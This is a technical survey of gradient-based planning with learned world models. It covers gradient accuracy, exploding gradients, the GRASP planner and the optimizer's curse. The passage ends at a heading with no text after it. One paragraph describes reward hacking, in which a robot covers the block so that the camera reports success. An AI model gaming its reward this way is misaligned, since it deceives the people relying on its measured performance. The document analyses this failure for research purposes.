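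Work on latent states also suggests that the way a model is made smooth matters. *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (2026) describes a world model trained with a penalty on the curvature of its latent trajectories, and proves that less curvature helps gradient planners converge. With a simple gradient planner, success rose by 20 to 60 percent when the robot executed the whole plan and by 20 to 30 percent with MPC. But smoothing can also erase differences between states that the policy needs. In a comparison in *Flowing Through States* (2026), an earlier method, TACO, produced smoother latent paths than the baseline in all three environments but did considerably worse in two of them.

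### Accurate values with inaccurate gradients

Suppose a model's prediction equals the true reward plus 0.01 sin(1000a). The error never exceeds 0.01, which would be excellent on held-out data, but the error's slope is 10 cos(1000a), which swings between −10 and 10. If the true slope is 0.8, as in the block-pushing example, the model's slope has the wrong sign at about 47 percent of actions. Gradient ascent would stop at one of the ripples, though they would hardly affect CEM's ranking of its samples.

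Smoothness rules out such ripples. Suppose that the error in the model's values is at most ε and that the slope of this error changes by at most M per unit of action. If the slope of the error is e at some action, it keeps the same sign for a distance of at least e/M on either side. Over that stretch the error changes by at least e²/M, but it can change by at most 2ε because it stays between −ε and ε. The error in the slope is therefore at most √(2εM). With ε = 0.01 and M = 4, this bound is 0.28, so where the true slope is 0.8, the model's slope has the correct sign. For the ripple, M is 10,000 and the bound is 14, which is too large to guarantee the sign. The argument also requires accurate values on both sides of the action, which nobody can check outside the training distribution.

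Schramm, Perrin-Gilbert and Carpentier (2025), in *First-order Sobolev Reinforcement Learning*, measured both kinds of error in a control problem with one state variable, one action variable and a known solution. A neural critic trained only on values had a mean squared error of 0.045 in its values and 0.43 in its action gradients. When they also trained the critic to match the derivatives of its targets, the value error fell by a little over two thirds, to 0.013, and the gradient error fell by 95%, to 0.021. The resulting policy's error fell to about a twelfth of its earlier level.

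### Training the gradient itself

DDPG and its relatives improve the policy with the critic's action gradient, yet they train the critic only to predict values. D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020), in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, show how this can mislead the policy. Let Q^π be the true total future reward under the current policy, Q̂ the critic's estimate, and L_π a limit on how strongly the policy's output responds to its weights. The error in the policy's gradient then satisfies

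$$\|\nabla_\theta J - \hat\nabla_\theta J\| \le \frac{L_\pi}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big\|\nabla_a\big(Q^\pi - \hat Q\big)\big\|$$

The right-hand side contains the error in the critic's slope but not the error in its value. D'Oro and Jaśkowski therefore designed MAGE, which trains the slope directly by reducing the derivative, with respect to the action, of the difference between the critic's prediction and its target. The target depends on the next state, which the action affects, so computing this derivative requires a differentiable world model, and errors in that model's derivatives enter the critic's training. Reducing the derivative alone led to degenerate solutions, for reasons D'Oro and Jaśkowski could not identify, so they also kept the ordinary value error in the loss.

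To check whether the critic's gradients had improved, D'Oro and Jaśkowski fixed a random policy for a simulated pendulum and computed the true action gradients from the exact equations. The MAGE critic gradually learned these gradients, while the conventional critic failed completely. On a set of simulated robot tasks, MAGE learned at least as fast as three comparison methods during the first 100,000 steps. One of these methods differed from MAGE only in the critic's loss, so the new loss probably explains MAGE's advantage over that method. MAGE took about twice as long to train.

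More accurate gradients seem to speed up learning without necessarily improving the final policy. MAGE eventually reached about the same reward as its counterpart without a model. Schramm and colleagues found something similar when they moved from their small problem to a simulated four-legged robot. Their critic took its derivatives from the simulator itself and learned faster and more steadily at first, but its final rewards were not consistently higher. D'Oro and Jaśkowski were surprised that conventional critics produce reasonably good policies despite such poor gradients. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) argues that randomness in the environment also makes the action gradients random, and proposes that the critic learn their distribution.

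Engineers use the same search to design things such as molecules or robot bodies, with the design in place of the action and a fixed set of past experiments as the data. Hoang, Fadhel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Surrogates for Offline Black-Box Optimization via Gradient Matching*, compare a search that follows the model's gradient with one that follows the true gradient from the same start. In each step of size λ, the two designs move apart by at most λ times the largest gap between the gradients. The distance already between them grows by a factor of at most 1 + λμ, where μ is the smoothness constant of the true function. If the true function's slope never exceeds ℓ, then after *m* steps the true scores of the two designs differ by at most

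$$m\lambda\ell\,(1+\lambda\mu)^{m-1}\,\max_x\|\nabla g(x) - \nabla \hat g(x)\|$$

where *g* is the true function and ĝ the model. As in MAGE's bound, value errors don't appear. Adding 5 to every prediction would leave the search unchanged.

Past experiments record scores, not gradients. But the difference between two designs' scores equals the gradient summed along the straight line between them, so Hoang and colleagues trained their model, MATCH-OPT, to make its own gradient add up to the recorded difference. If the sum were exact, this would constrain only the difference between the model's two scores, which a fine ripple between the designs would barely change. Hoang and colleagues instead estimate the sum from six points on the line, which gives the loss some control over the gradient itself. They also keep an ordinary value loss. However, the lines run between recorded designs, while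 the bound depends on the largest gap anywhere, including regions without data.

In a comparison of ten methods on six benchmark tasks, MATCH-OPT had the best average rank, although it came first on only one. Its best design for the body of a four-legged robot scored 0.931, compared with 0.271 for plain gradient ascent on an ordinary model. For DNA sequences of length ten, plain gradient ascent scored higher, 0.966 against 0.924.

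Gradient matching seems to need plenty of data. In *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks*, Fadhel, Tran and colleagues (2026) gave ten methods only the worst-scoring 1 percent of each dataset. MATCH-OPT's average rank was 6.92, behind plain gradient ascent at 5.17. It did better than gradient ascent on the two robot-design tasks but worse on all four DNA or RNA sequence tasks. The paper's own method, OptBias, had the best average rank, 1.33. It trains a model by gradient matching on many artificial functions fitted loosely to the recorded data, then adjusts the model to the real data. OptBias relies on the true function being reasonably smooth, at least where its scores are high.

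### Networks with a single peak

Smooth models with accurate gradients can still have many peaks. Amos, Xu and Kolter (2016), in *Input Convex Neural Networks*, removed this problem by restricting the network itself. Their networks are convex in chosen inputs, so any local minimum is also the lowest point. If the network predicts a cost, the corresponding reward is concave, and gradient search can find the model's best action from any start. Each layer computes

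$$z_{l+1} = h\big(W^{(z)}_l z_l + W^{(x)}_l x + b_l\big)$$

where *x* is the network's input and *z* the output of the layer before. Two conditions make the result convex in *x*: the weights W^(z) between layers must not be negative, and the activation *h* must be convex and never decrease, as with ReLU. The proof works layer by layer, since adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives a convex function, and so does applying *h* to one. The weights W^(x), which bring in the original input, can have either sign. A partial version is convex in the action but not in the state, so the best action can still depend on the situation in complicated ways.

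Even with this restriction, the networks can approximate any convex function on a bounded region as closely as desired, as *Scalable Computations of Wasserstein Barycenter via Input Convex Neural Networks* (2020) notes. Planning over several steps requires a further restriction, because each prediction becomes the next input. *Real-Time Machine-Learning-Based Optimization Using Input Convex Long Short-Term Memory Network* (2023) states that in feedforward networks, the W^(x) weights must also be nonnegative. Such a network can't represent an output that falls as an input rises, unless engineers change how they encode the inputs.

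If the true reward is not concave in the action, the model's single peak can be in the wrong place. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left (a = −1) or on the right (a = 1), each with a reward of 1, while going straight ahead (a = 0) causes a collision and earns 0. A concave function's value at the middle action must be at least the average of its values at the other two. If the recordings contain all three actions equally often, the concave function with the lowest squared error predicts 2/3 for each, so a search could return a = 0 and send the robot into the obstacle. The training data already includes the collisions, and more recordings of the same three actions would not help.

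## Why gradients fail over many predicted steps

In the obstacle example, gradient ascent finds the model's best action, and the robot crashes because the model is wrong. Over many predicted steps, the search often fails to find the model's best plan and ends with one whose predicted reward is low. This failure is easier to notice than model exploitation because the predicted reward can be checked without executing the plan.

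### Fifty factors in a row

The backward pass multiplies by ∂m/∂s once for every predicted step. This matrix of derivatives, called the Jacobian, gives the change in the next state for a small change in the current one. If J_t is the Jacobian at step *t*, the first action affects the last state by

$$\frac{\partial s_{H+1}}{\partial a_1} = J_H\,J_{H-1}\cdots J_2\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_1}$$

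With a single state variable, each Jacobian is just a number. If that number is 1.2 at every step, the product over 50 steps is about 9,100, and the gradient explodes. If it is 0.8, the product is about 0.000014, and the gradient vanishes.

A vanishing gradient can be correct. Heating a draughty room in the morning barely changes its temperature at night, so a planner controlling the night temperature is right to ignore the morning's heating. The vanishing gradient is a fault if the effect lasts in reality and fades only in the model.

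Reducing the step size to control an exploding gradient can make planning extremely slow, because states usually have several components that behave differently. Suppose a state has two components, each controlled by its own 50 actions, and the cost is the squared distance of the last state from a goal. Disturbances grow by a factor of 1.2 per predicted step in the first component and shrink by a factor of 0.8 in the second. With a step size small enough for the first component, halving the second's error takes about 47 million gradient steps. Psenka and colleagues prove for linear models that if the actions can influence a component that grows, the smoothness constant *L* of the planning problem, which limits the step size, rises at least as fast as the growth factor to the power 2(*H* − 1), where *H* is the number of predicted steps.

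Gradients also explode at abrupt boundaries. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) studies networks that feed their own state back in at every step. It notes that gradients explode when a small change moves the state into a different basin of attraction, so that the system settles into different long-term behaviour. Similarly, a small change in a hand's path can determine whether it catches the corner of a block or just misses it.

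### Chaos and contact

In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially until two nearly identical starts lead to unrelated outcomes. In *PIPPS*, Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018) found this chaos in a learned model with rollouts of only about 30 steps. Their task was to swing up a pole attached to a cart and balance it. The model predicted a mean and a spread for each next state, so every rollout included random draws. They moved the policy's weights along a fixed random direction and, at each point, averaged the gradients of 1,000 rollouts.

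At one end of this line the average gradient was accurate. At the other end its variance was about 400,000 times larger, so an accurate estimate would have needed about 400 million rollouts. Following the gradient there would have amounted to a random walk, even with shorter steps, because its direction was random. Yet two separate checks suggested that the expected cost changed smoothly along the whole line. The cost of a single rollout was a jagged function of the state, with steep slopes in both directions. These slopes cancel when averaged over enough rollouts, but 1,000 was far too few.

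The costs themselves stay within a limited range, however steep their slopes. Reinforce-style estimates use only the costs, so they avoid this problem. Suh and colleagues, in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, bound the variance of such an estimate by

$$\frac{B_V^2\,B_\pi^2}{N}\cdot\frac{H\,n}{\sigma^2}$$

Here *N* is the number of rollouts, *n* is the number of random values added at each step, and σ is their standard deviation. B_V is the largest possible total cost, and B_π limits how strongly the policy's output responds to its weights. The formula does not include the model's derivatives. Going from 50 steps to 100 doubles *H* and may also raise B_V, because the total cost has more terms. If a derivative grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, those 50 extra steps can multiply its variance by 9,100², or about 83 million.

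Gradient-free estimates tend to have lower error when the motion is chaotic, when contacts are stiff, or when the cost jumps. Suh and colleagues showed the effect of stiffness by simulating one block pushing another over 200 steps, with the contact modelled as a spring. The planner that used derivatives did better with a soft spring, but the planner that used only costs did better when the spring was 100 times stiffer. On a double pendulum, a standard example of chaos, the derivative-based estimate had higher variance than the gradient-free one once the horizon was long enough.

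Because σ² is in the denominator and *n* is in the numerator, costs alone give a poor estimate when there is little noise or there are many dimensions. Derivatives are then worth having if the motion is smooth. The learning experiments of Parmas and colleagues fit this. At their standard noise level, 96 percent of cart-pole runs succeeded with the Reinforce-style estimate and 74 percent with derivatives. With a hundredth of the noise variance, the figures were 57 and 69 percent, respectively. On a low-noise unicycle task, they were 47 and 80 percent.

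Combining the two estimates worked better than using either alone in all three comparisons, with success rates of 99, 82 and 94 percent. At each step of the backward pass, Parmas and colleagues compute both estimates, weight each by the inverse of its variance, and pass the combined gradient to the preceding step. The estimate based on derivatives therefore gets a large weight over short stretches and a small one once it has become noisy.

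The weights are calculated from estimated variances, and a low estimate can hide a large error, as it did for the reward with a single step. If a derivative is 1,000 in one rollout out of 1,000 and 0 in the rest, its mean is 1, but a batch of 100 rollouts has a 90 percent chance of containing only zeros. The estimated variance is then 0, so the derivatives get all the weight. Suh and colleagues guard against this by limiting the weight on derivatives when the two estimates disagree. Onoda and colleagues object that the Reinforce estimate is often too noisy to serve as a check, and that the method needs tuning for each task.

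In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) found that the variance of the gradient for a simulated four-legged robot grew exponentially with rollout length, even where the average cost looked smooth. When they trained a walking policy by passing gradients back through all 400 steps, no setting in an extensive search produced a useful policy, and clipping large gradients didn't help. PPO, which does not differentiate the simulator, easily outperformed all their gradient-based attempts.

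Metz and Suh worked with simulators, where the programmer sets how abrupt contacts are. Metz and colleagues suggest that learned approximations are often better behaved, which agrees with PWM's results on stiff contacts. But the cart-pole experiment shows that a learned model can still be chaotic.

### When every small change looks worse

A planner that improves one action sequence in a deterministic model has no sampling noise, so its gradient is exact, but the loss may still be a jagged function of the actions. Psenka and colleagues took a 50-action plan in Push-T, varied it along two random directions, and plotted the predicted distance between the last state and the goal. The surface was rough, with many dips where gradient descent could stop.

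Push-T would have local optima even if the surface were perfectly smooth, because the hand sometimes has to go around the block before it can push it towards the mark. A cost based only on the last state does not penalise this detour. But gradient descent changes the plan gradually, and the plans between "stay still" and "go around" are no better than staying still, because some miss the block and others knock it further from the mark. A cost that also counts intermediate states gives early actions a stronger signal, as Agrawal and colleagues intended, but it also penalises the detour.

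Averaging over random rollouts doesn't always remove this problem. When Parmas and colleagues changed the cost so that the pole could swing up from either side, the success rate of their mixed estimate fell from 99 to 48 percent. They suspect that some rollouts went one way and some the other, which left the policy with no clear direction to improve in.

### Shorter rollouts with a critic

The simplest remedy is to differentiate through fewer steps. A gradient that grows by a factor of 1.2 per step grows by a factor of only 1.7 over three steps, the horizon of *Dream-MPC*, and about 18 over 16 steps, the horizon of PWM. Both methods use a critic to estimate the return beyond the horizon.

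Without a critic, shortening the backward pass introduces a bias. Metz and colleagues tried this on their four-legged robot by keeping the 400-step rollout but cutting the gradient at regular intervals. With short intervals, the robot learned to lunge a short distance and stay on its feet. With long intervals, training failed as before. The robot learned to walk only within a narrow range of intermediate intervals.

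A critic supplies the missing long-term signal, but the search then depends on the critic's slope, which may be inaccurate even where its values are accurate. A critic also has to learn the rewards of a particular task, which makes it awkward for a planner that gets a new goal image each time, unless the critic takes the goal as an input.

Another option is to build a model that cannot amplify differences. Metz and colleagues mention a protein model trained so that each step multiplies a difference by at most about 1. If the factor never exceeded 1, the model could not be chaotic. But such a model misrepresents any system in which small differences do grow.

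### Intermediate states as variables

A different approach keeps the long horizon but breaks up the chain. Instead of computing each state from the one before, the planner treats the intermediate states as unknowns, like the actions, and penalises any mismatch between neighbours:

$$\min_{s,a}\ \sum_{t=1}^{H}\big\|m(s_t,a_t)-s_{t+1}\big\|^2,\qquad s_1 \text{ and } s_{H+1}=g \text{ fixed}$$

Here *g* is the goal state. If the sum reaches zero, the states form a rollout of the model that ends at the goal. While the sum is above zero, the states may break the model's rules, for example by passing through a wall, and the planner gradually repairs the path. Engineers have long used versions of this idea, called collocation or multiple shooting, for systems with known equations.

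Each state appears in only two terms, so the gradient contains no long product of Jacobians, and the computer can evaluate all the predictions in parallel. Psenka and colleagues prove that for linear models the smoothness constant *L* has an upper bound that does not depend on the horizon. For a single state variable with a growth factor of 1.2 and an action coefficient of 1, the bound is about 21, whereas an ordinary rollout of 50 steps has an *L* of at least 115 million. A small *L* permits large gradient steps but does not guarantee that a few will be enough.

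With learned image models, the extra freedom creates a new problem. Psenka and colleagues took three states far from the goal and moved each one slightly along the gradient. From the altered states, the model predicted that an action of zero would reach the goal in a single step. Image classifiers have the same weakness, and the inputs that exploit it are called adversarial examples. In the sum above, shifting a state by 0.01 adds only about 0.0001 to the term before it, while the term after it can fall almost to zero. The planner appears to have solved the task, but the plan fails when it rolls out the actions from the real starting state, because the altered state never occurs.

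### GRASP

Psenka and colleagues designed their planner, GRASP, to keep the separate states without following these misleading gradients. It minimises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big\|m(\bar s_t,a_t)-s_{t+1}\big\|^2+\gamma\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big\|m(\bar s_t,a_t)-g\big\|^2$$

The bar over s_t means that the gradient is blocked there. The model receives the current value of the state, but the backward pass treats that value as a constant.

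1. Encode the current image and the goal image as latent states. Place the intermediate states on a straight line between them, add some noise, and set all actions to zero.
2. Run the model on every state and its action in parallel.
3. Change each action along its gradient, and move each intermediate state towards the model's prediction from the state before it.
4. Add Gaussian noise to the intermediate states, but not to the actions.
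5. At regular intervals, replace the states with a true rollout of the current actions, and improve the actions by ordinary gradient descent through that rollout.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, return the actions.

The planner needs the second sum because blocking the gradient removes most of the information about the goal. With only the first sum, the states would settle into the rollout that the current actions produce, even if it ended far from the goal. The second sum pulls every prediction towards the goal, with a strength set by γ, which makes the planner greedy again. Psenka and colleagues prove that for linear models, under certain conditions, the procedure without noise converges at a rate that does not depend on the horizon, but they note that it converges to the greedy path.

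Noise helps the planner find detours by moving a state to one side. The planner then adjusts the preceding action to reach the new position. If the actions are held fixed, the noisy states form a cloud around the model's one-step predictions. The cloud's width depends on the noise and the step size but not on the horizon, whereas noise added during an ordinary rollout would accumulate from step to step.

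The occasional rollouts in step 5 are necessary because of another theorem, which covers differentiable losses that depend on the model only through its predictions along the plan. If the gradients of such a loss ignore the model's state derivatives, its minima cannot match the valid plans exactly for every model. The proof uses a plan with two actions. If the gradient for the middle state never involves the model's state derivative, the chain rule implies that the loss cannot depend on the second prediction. Two models can agree on the first step but disagree about which middle state leads to the goal. The loss then has the same minima for both models, even though their valid plans differ. GRASP therefore uses an inexact objective for most of the search and the full gradient for the final corrections.

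### What the Push-T results measure

Psenka and colleagues write that all their metrics measure success "under the learned world model". Read literally, this means that a trial succeeds if the model predicts that the plan reaches the goal region, even if the plan would miss it in the simulator. The phrase could also mean that they executed plans made with a learned model, but they report no separate figures for execution. If the literal reading is correct, the results measure how well each planner searches the model but not how many of its plans would work. A planner that was better at exploiting the model's errors would also score higher.

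The table shows the success rate and the median planning time of successful trials, with 500 trials per entry. LatCo is an earlier planner that optimises states and actions together without blocking the state gradients.

| Horizon | CEM | Plain gradient | LatCo | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 61.4%, 35 s | 51.0%, 18 s | 15.0%, 598 s | 59.0%, 9 s |
| 50 | 30.2%, 96 s | 37.6%, 76 s | 4.2%, 1,115 s | 43.4%, 15 s |
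| 60 | 7.2%, 83 s | 16.4%, 147 s | 2.0%, 232 s | 26.2%, 49 s |
| 70 | 7.8%, 156 s | 12.0%, 103 s | 0% | 16.0%, 80 s |
| 80 | 2.8%, 132 s | 6.4%, 161 s | 0% | 10.4%, 59 s |

GRASP had the highest success rate from horizon 50 onwards and was the fastest at every horizon. At horizon 50 it led the plain gradient by 5.8 points, which is about as large a gap as chance could produce between two sets of 500 trials, but its lead at horizon 60 is clearer. All four planners got much worse as the horizon grew, and even GRASP failed in nine out of ten trials at horizon 80. LatCo's results show that separate states alone are not enough.

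At short horizons, CEM did as well as GRASP or better. On Push-T, both succeeded in every trial at horizon 10. CEM succeeded in 96.0 percent of trials at horizon 20 and GRASP in 89.2 percent, and at horizon 30 they succeeded in 76.0 and 75.2 percent. CEM also did better at every short horizon in a task with a single wall. GRASP was faster on Push-T at horizon 30, with a median time of 9 seconds against CEM's 24.

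Psenka and colleagues also removed parts of GRASP one at a time at horizon 40. Letting the state gradients through lowered the success rate from 59.0 to 46.6 percent. Removing the noise lowered it to 54.8 percent, and removing the occasional full rollouts lowered it to 1.6 percent. GRASP therefore depends heavily on the ordinary gradient descent it was meant to improve on. An ordinary rollout planner with noise and a cost on every state reached 55.8 percent, with a margin of error of 4.4 points, so GRASP may not find successful plans more often than a well-tuned conventional planner at this horizon.

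*GRASP*, a poster by Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, adds results from other world models. The GRASP planner had the highest success rate in all five comparisons, including 70 percent on a reaching task, compared with 38 percent for CEM. Four of the five comparisons used modified versions of the planner, one of which replaced the gradient descent in step 5 with CEM.

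The poster also explains why GRASP uses action gradients but not state gradients. Latent states have many dimensions, and the training data covers only a thin surface in that space, so the model's response to a step off the surface is largely arbitrary. Actions have few dimensions, and the training data covers them densely. This is a good argument for a single action but a weaker one for a long plan, because a plan of 50 two-dimensional actions has 100 components, and the training data can contain only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

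## Why a search finds the model's errors

A single action is enough to show how a search can go wrong outside the training data, even when the model is almost perfect within it.

Suppose the true reward of an action a is a − a², so the best action is 0.5, with a reward of 0.25. The model is a straight line fitted to the rewards of recorded actions spread evenly between 0 and 0.4. The line with the lowest squared error is 0.6a + 0.027. Over the recorded range, its error is at most 0.027 and its slope has the right sign. The search starts at 0.2 and follows the line's gradient with a step size of 0.5. The slope is 0.6 everywhere, so each step adds 0.3 to the action.

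| Action | Predicted reward | True reward | Optimism | Slope of true reward | Slope of optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.35 | −0.6 | 1.2 |
| 1.1 | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.80 | −1.2 | 1.8 |
| 1.4 | 0.87 | −0.56 | 1.43 | −1.8 | 2.4 |

The first step lands on the best action, which is outside the data, so leaving the data isn't harmful in itself. But the line has the same slope everywhere, so the computer keeps going. After four steps, the predicted reward has risen from 0.15 to 0.87, but the true reward is negative, which is worse than the reward of zero for an action of 0.

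### What counts as model exploitation

Half of the predicted gain of 0.18 on the first step was real, and the rest was optimism. Every later step was model exploitation, because the true reward fell and the predicted gain came entirely from optimism.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition in terms of policies. Let J(π) be the total reward that a policy π can expect in the real environment, and Ĵ(π) the total that the world model predicts for it. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ with

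$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi)$$

In the example, the actions 0.5 and 1.4 are a reversed pair. This definition describes only the model, and a model can contain many reversed pairs that no search comes near. Exploitation, as used here, also requires a search that moves from the better action in a pair to the worse one.

Several other failures look similar. One is ordinary prediction error, which occurs without any search. The line's prediction is 0.027 too high for an action of 0.4 and 0.013 too low for an action of 0.2, but its errors average out to zero over the recorded range. Someone who picked a recorded action at random would therefore, on average, get about the result the line predicted.

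Compounding error also occurs without a search. *Revisiting Model-based Value Expansion* (2022) describes it as the drift between a modelled trajectory and the true one when both start in the same state and use the same actions. If each prediction is off by at most ε, and each step multiplies an existing difference by at most *K*, the error after *H* steps can reach ε(K^H − 1)/(K − 1), which matches the growth rate in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). With ε = 0.01 and K = 1.2, that is 0.26 after ten steps and 455 after 50. The search still goes wrong with the straight line, which predicts only one step and so has no compounding error. In a long rollout, compounding makes the errors larger, and they differ from plan to plan, so the search has more overestimates to find.

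When the reward is wrongly specified, the model may be entirely correct. Suppose a camera measures the distance between the block and its mark, and reads zero when the arm covers both. A good model predicts the zero, so the robot covers the block and gets a perfect reading. Researchers call this reward hacking. The optimism is zero because the action brings exactly the reward that the model predicted. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a one-way relation between reward hacking and the exploitation of model errors. Whenever a world model reverses the ranking of two policies, some wrong reward function reverses the same ranking in the real environment. The converse fails when the reward depends only on the action. A wrong reward can then still reverse the ranking, but a wrong world model can't, because the predicted states don't affect the score. The two problems are harder to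 tell apart when the learned model predicts human approval.

A failed search, finally, ends with a low predicted reward, whereas an exploited model reports success.

### Errors within reach of the search

The search is likely to exploit the model's errors because the model is wrong about some of the actions the search can reach. Among those it can reach, the search favours actions that the model overrates, and the predicted reward doesn't show which ones these are.

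A planner needs only the order of the plans, not their exact values, so a learned model's errors may be harmless if they never put a worse plan ahead of a better one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, a world model either ranks all the policies as the environment does, gives them all the same value, or reverses at least one pair. This holds when the set of policies is large, for example when it contains some policy and all sufficiently small changes to it. A model that misses some of the differences between policies, but not all of them, therefore also ranks a worse policy above a better one. The proof uses gradients. If some small change to a policy raises its true value and lowers its predicted value, the policies before and after the change are a reversed pair.

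Restricting the planner to a short list of policies doesn't restore the guarantee for world models, as the paper shows with a counterexample. It does for reward functions, because under mild conditions any finite list allows a simplified reward that never reverses the ranking of two policies. But a reversal may be tiny, and the theorem doesn't establish whether a search would find it. Under a relaxed definition of exploitation, the paper derives a horizon within which planning is safe.

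The model can also have errors within the training distribution that the usual checks don't detect. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) traced the failures of one navigation planner to its training data. For each unit of action, the agent moved two units in the images but one in the stored positions. The world model learned both rates, and its error on validation data was still normal.

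Clipping actions to their recorded range can help keep the search away from the model's errors. In the example, clipping every action to 0.4 would have ended the search with a true reward of 0.24, almost the best possible. Clipping protects less in a long plan, because the sequence as a whole can be new even when each action is within its recorded range. When Tian and colleagues clipped the actions in a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the planner failed on as many problems as before, because few of its actions had been out of range.

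Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* that valid designs, such as those for proteins, often form a thin surface in a space with many dimensions. A search that changes all the numbers in such a design at once will usually leave both the surface and the data. If the model overestimates scores there, the search will move towards designs that actually score badly or can't exist.

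### Selection: the optimizer's curse

It isn't obvious that a search should favour overestimates. It also favours good actions, and a model without any bias underrates an action as often as it overrates one. The answer comes from decision analysis, where James Smith and Robert Winkler called the effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Their version has a list of options, and an estimate for each that is correct on average. Let *i* be the option with the highest predicted reward r̂ and *j* the one with the highest true reward *r*. Then

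$$\hat r_i - r_i \;\ge\; \hat r_i - r_j \;\ge\; \hat r_j - r_j$$

The first inequality holds because no option has a higher true reward than *j*, and the second because no option has a higher predicted reward than *i*. The last term is the error for *j*, which averages zero because the choice of *j* doesn't depend on the estimates. The first term, the overestimate of the chosen option's reward, therefore can't have a negative average. In practice its average is positive whenever the errors sometimes change the choice.

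The effect grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly. Suppose every option has a true reward of 0 and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for this case. On average, the best-looking of three options looks 0.85 better than it is, and the best-looking of ten looks 1.54 better. The same calculation gives 2.5 for 100 options and only about 4.9 for a million.

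Disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good. Smith and Winkler also considered three options with true rewards of −Δ, 0 and Δ. At Δ = 1, the average disappointment is 0.54, and the best option has the highest estimate 73 percent of the time. At Δ = 2, the figures are 0.21 and 92 percent. These figures are from a published correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007), because a simulation mistake made those in the original paper too low. So when the real differences between actions are large compared with the model's errors, choosing the action with the highest score usually gives a good one.

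A search tends to lose this advantage as it proceeds. CEM begins with very different plans, some far better than others, and ends with a cluster of similar ones. The real differences within the cluster are small, but the model's errors may not shrink at the same rate. Tian and colleagues executed 50 of CEM's candidate plans from the same round and compared their predicted and true costs. In round 10, on average 85 percent of a predicted difference between two plans was real. In round 20 it was 44 percent, so by then CEM was selecting mostly on model error.

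When all options are equally good, choosing an overrated one yields less reward than predicted, but no less than any other choice would. The search loses reward when the model's errors are larger for some actions than for others. Suppose it compares 50 familiar actions, each with a true reward of 0 and an error of about 0.1, with 50 unfamiliar ones, each with a true reward of −1 and an error of about 1. The highest predicted reward will be about 0.2 among the familiar actions and about 1.2 among the unfamiliar ones. More than 99 percent of the time, the search picks an unfamiliar action and gets a reward of −1. The larger errors are enough to cause this, even if the model isn't biased in favour of unfamiliar actions, because the search uses only the highest predictions.

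The same reasoning applies to a continuous range of actions. If training on many different datasets would give predictions that are right on average for every action, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a \hat r(a)\big] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(a)\big] = \max_a r(a)$$

The model's highest prediction is therefore, on average, at least as high as the highest true reward of any action. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives this kind of bias from Jensen's inequality and relates it to overfitting, in which a network fits chance patterns in its training data. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) stresses that a model can be highly accurate on its training data and still have this bias. The term "winner's curse" comes from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

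Selection alone doesn't explain the result on the straight line. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.027 would make the best of a million actions look only about 0.13 too good, but the search on the line ended with an optimism of 1.43. A learned model's errors aren't independent, because neighbouring actions get similar predictions and so tend to have similar errors. Smith and Winkler noted that shared errors reduce the disappointment, since an error common to all the options can't affect the choice between them. For a hundred nearly identical pushes, the effect would be far smaller than 2.5. But an error that changes gradually from one action to the next also has a slope, and a gradient search can follow that slope.

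### Direction: the slope of the error

Write the predicted reward as the true reward plus the optimism *e*. The action gradient then splits in the same way:

$$\nabla_a \hat r = \nabla_a r + \nabla_a e$$

One part points towards better actions, and the other towards actions that the model overrates more. The computer calculates only the sum of the two. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, use this decomposition to explain why a planner can keep lowering its predicted cost after its plans have stopped improving. In the table above, the two slopes add up to 0.6 in every row. At the starting action, the whole slope comes from the true reward. At 0.5, it all comes from optimism. Beyond that, the true reward slopes the other way, and the slope of the optimism outweighs it.

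For a small step of size α along the predicted gradient, the true reward changes by about

$$\alpha\,\nabla r\cdot(\nabla r+\nabla e) = \alpha\big(\|\nabla r\|^2 + \nabla r\cdot\nabla e\big)$$

If the gradient of the optimism, ∇e, is perpendicular to the true gradient, ∇r, the second term is zero. The true reward rises as it should, and the prediction only exaggerates the improvement. The true reward falls only if ∇e points against ∇r strongly enough to make the sum negative.

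This makes exploitation more likely late in a search than early. Far from the best action, the true gradient is usually large, so a moderate error in the slope doesn't change the search direction much. Near the best action, the true gradient approaches zero, so even a small slope in the optimism can carry the search past it. In a maze task, Liu and colleagues found that the first steps brought real gains and later steps mostly added optimism. If the search converges, the gradient of the predicted reward is zero at that point, so ∇e = −∇r. Any small change that would increase the true reward then lowers the optimism by the same amount, so the predicted reward doesn't change.

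Liu and colleagues also distinguish comparing plans from improving them. Comparing the plans in a given set requires only that the differences between the model's errors on them be small, while improving a plan also requires the right slope at every point along the way. The straight line correctly ranks any actions in the recorded range, because both the line and the true reward rise all the way from 0 to 0.4, but following its gradient still leads to 1.4.

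### Dimension: many small changes

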